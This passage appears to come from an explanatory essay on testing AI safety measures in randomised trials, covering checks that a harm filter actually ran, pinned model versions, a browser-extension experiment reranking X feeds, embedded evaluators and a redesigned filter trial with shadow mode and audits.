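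This reading assumes that the filter helps people who turn it on after an email as much as people who use it only when it is on by default. It also assumes that a message has the same direct effect whatever its strength. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, people who turn on a filter after one email may already be cautious. Dividing the sample into four groups also makes the estimates less precise.

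Researchers can use the same idea when the company controls delivery, by having the filter check a randomly assigned 0%, 50% or 100% of an account's replies. If harm falls steadily as the share of checked replies rises, the filter probably works. If all the groups have the same rate of harm, the filter may be useless, or it may have run on none of them despite the settings, so this design still needs an independent check that the filter ran.

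### Pinned versions and a change log

Even if researchers know where the filter ran, a null result is hard to interpret if the chatbot changed during the trial. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed that providers guarantee a fixed version throughout a study and give version numbers to both the model and its configuration. They also suggested secure environments where researchers can use an old version without the provider releasing it to the public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends pinning versions to protect against bias.

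Pinning lets researchers say which system their estimate describes, but Harrison and colleagues point out that a result can be valid for the version studied while becoming less relevant to the version people use. They describe an AI tutor as a "versioned configuration" of technology, teaching functions and ways of using it, so the model's version number alone doesn't identify the treatment.

Sometimes a provider can't freeze a system, for instance because it has to repair a security flaw. The next best option is to log what changed, when and for which groups. If an update reaches everyone on day 12, researchers can estimate the treatment effect separately before and after it. If it reaches only the comparison group, they can limit the main analysis to the first 11 days, though this leaves them with less data. Tests of the served model can catch some changes that the provider leaves out of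 the log.

### Changing X's feed from the user's browser

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by delivering the treatment themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the researchers did this for a change to the feed on X. Piccardi and colleagues published the experiment in *Science* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

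American participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened their feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The server picked out posts with at least four of the eight signs, reordered the feed and sent it back. This took about three seconds the first time a participant opened the feed, in both the treatment and control groups.

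The trial ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, with no changes to participants' feeds for the first three. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, which 727 participants completed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, which 529 completed, it inserted more of them. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100.

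| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth, survey after the trial (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Change in warmth, questions within the feed (95% interval) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

Northeastern University reports the published effects as about 2 points in each direction. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading the feed, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in emotions in the survey afterwards.

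The exposure figures would have made a null result informative. If the group with fewer hostile posts had shown no change in warmth, with the same precision, the interval would have been about −2 to +2 points. That would have ruled out an increase in warmth of more than about 2 points from removing most hostile posts from view for a week. A null result in the group with more hostile posts would have been weaker evidence about hostile posts in general, because exposure rose by less than a quarter.

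However, the trial was less precise than planned. The researchers chose sample sizes to give a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 points, but the confidence interval from the post-trial survey implies only about an even chance of detecting a 2-point effect from fewer hostile posts.

This design also avoids much of the dispute over the Facebook feed experiment. X could have changed its algorithm during the trial, but both groups' feeds started from X's own ranking, so an update would have affected them in the same way. An update could still have changed the size of the effect, for example by leaving fewer hostile posts to move. The researchers could have noticed such a change because they recorded what both groups saw. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed before the treatment began.

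The experiment used a form of shadow mode too. In both the treatment and control groups, the extension placed survey questions in the feed where a hostile post would have been. In the final survey, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues have also released data and analysis code, so others can check the calculations.

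The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and the researchers told participants to use X only on the web. Any use of the phone app would have diluted the treatment without appearing in the extension's records. Of the roughly 5,600 people who started the screening, 1,256 completed the trial. Some of the rest used the wrong device or saw too little political content, and others may not have wanted to install software that reads their feed.

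An extension could deliver some AI safety measures in the same way, such as placing a warning above a chatbot or hiding harmful replies before the user sees them. It can't retrain the model or change what happens on the provider's servers. Even on X, Piccardi and colleagues could add hostile posts only by taking them from other participants' feeds, because they couldn't access all of the platform's posts.

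### What embedded evaluators could verify

When only the provider can deliver a measure, the alternative is to embed an outsider in the company. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding third-party evaluators, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could help with a randomised trial only if the company gave them access to the code and the live servers. The evaluator could then confirm that the switch follows the random assignment and that the filter's output reaches users. They could also draw the audit sample without telling the engineers, keep their own change log and check that both groups get the same chatbot. Over months at the company, they could notice changes that an inspector would miss on a single visit.

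An evaluator with access only to a test copy of the model could measure what the filter does when it runs, but not how often it ran for real users. Even full access to the servers wouldn't show whether users read a warning, or whether comparison users had a similar filter on another service. The evaluator would still depend on the company for access.

### The filter trial, redesigned

The company could rerun the filter trial with shadow mode, a blind audit and a positive control. It would randomly assign 30,000 accounts to three equal groups. The filter would act in the first group and run in shadow mode in the second, and the third would get the blunt filter. An outside auditor would draw 500 accounts from each of the first two groups, all with at least one flagged reply, and check which version of that reply the user received. The auditor would also rerun the filter on the original replies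 from a separate random sample of accounts to check the shadow log, and would confirm that the blunt filter withheld replies in the third group.

Suppose the company wants to know whether the filter halves harm where it runs, from 10% to 5% of accounts. The main comparison covers accounts the filter reached in the first group and those it would have reached in the second. If the rate of harm is 0.4 points lower in the first group, the result is null, but its meaning depends on the other evidence:

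| Accounts the filter reached | What the auditor found | Effect of the blunt filter | What the null means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Flagged replies rewritten only in the first group | Large reduction | The filter doesn't halve harm where it runs |
| 20% | Flagged replies rewritten only in the first group | Large reduction | The filter doesn't halve harm on the accounts it reached, but the trial didn't test it on the other 80% |
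| 90% | 5% of flagged replies rewritten in the first group | Large reduction | The filter found harm but seldom acted, so the trial didn't test the rewriting |
| 90% | Flagged replies rewritten in both groups | Large reduction | The comparison group had the filter too, so the trial didn't test it |
| 90% | Flagged replies rewritten only in the first group | None | The trial probably can't measure harm correctly |

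If the filter reached 90% of accounts, the interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.5 points. That rules out a halving by a wide margin, as well as the 1.5-point reduction that would justify the computing cost. If it reached 20%, the interval runs from −2.3 to +1.5 points. That still rules out a halving on the accounts the filter reached, which the original trial could not do at the same reach, but a 2-point reduction remains possible.

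When only 5% of flagged replies are rewritten, dividing the interval by 0.05 gives a possible reduction of 26 percentage points, which is more than the 10% rate of harm. The null result therefore sets no limit on how much the filter could reduce harm. The blunt filter's success shows that the fault is in the ordinary filter's software rather than in the servers they share.

In the last case, the blunt filter withheld replies as intended, but the measured rate of harm didn't fall. The program that counts harmful replies may be reading the originals instead of the versions users received. If the company has stored both versions, it can count again without rerunning the trial.
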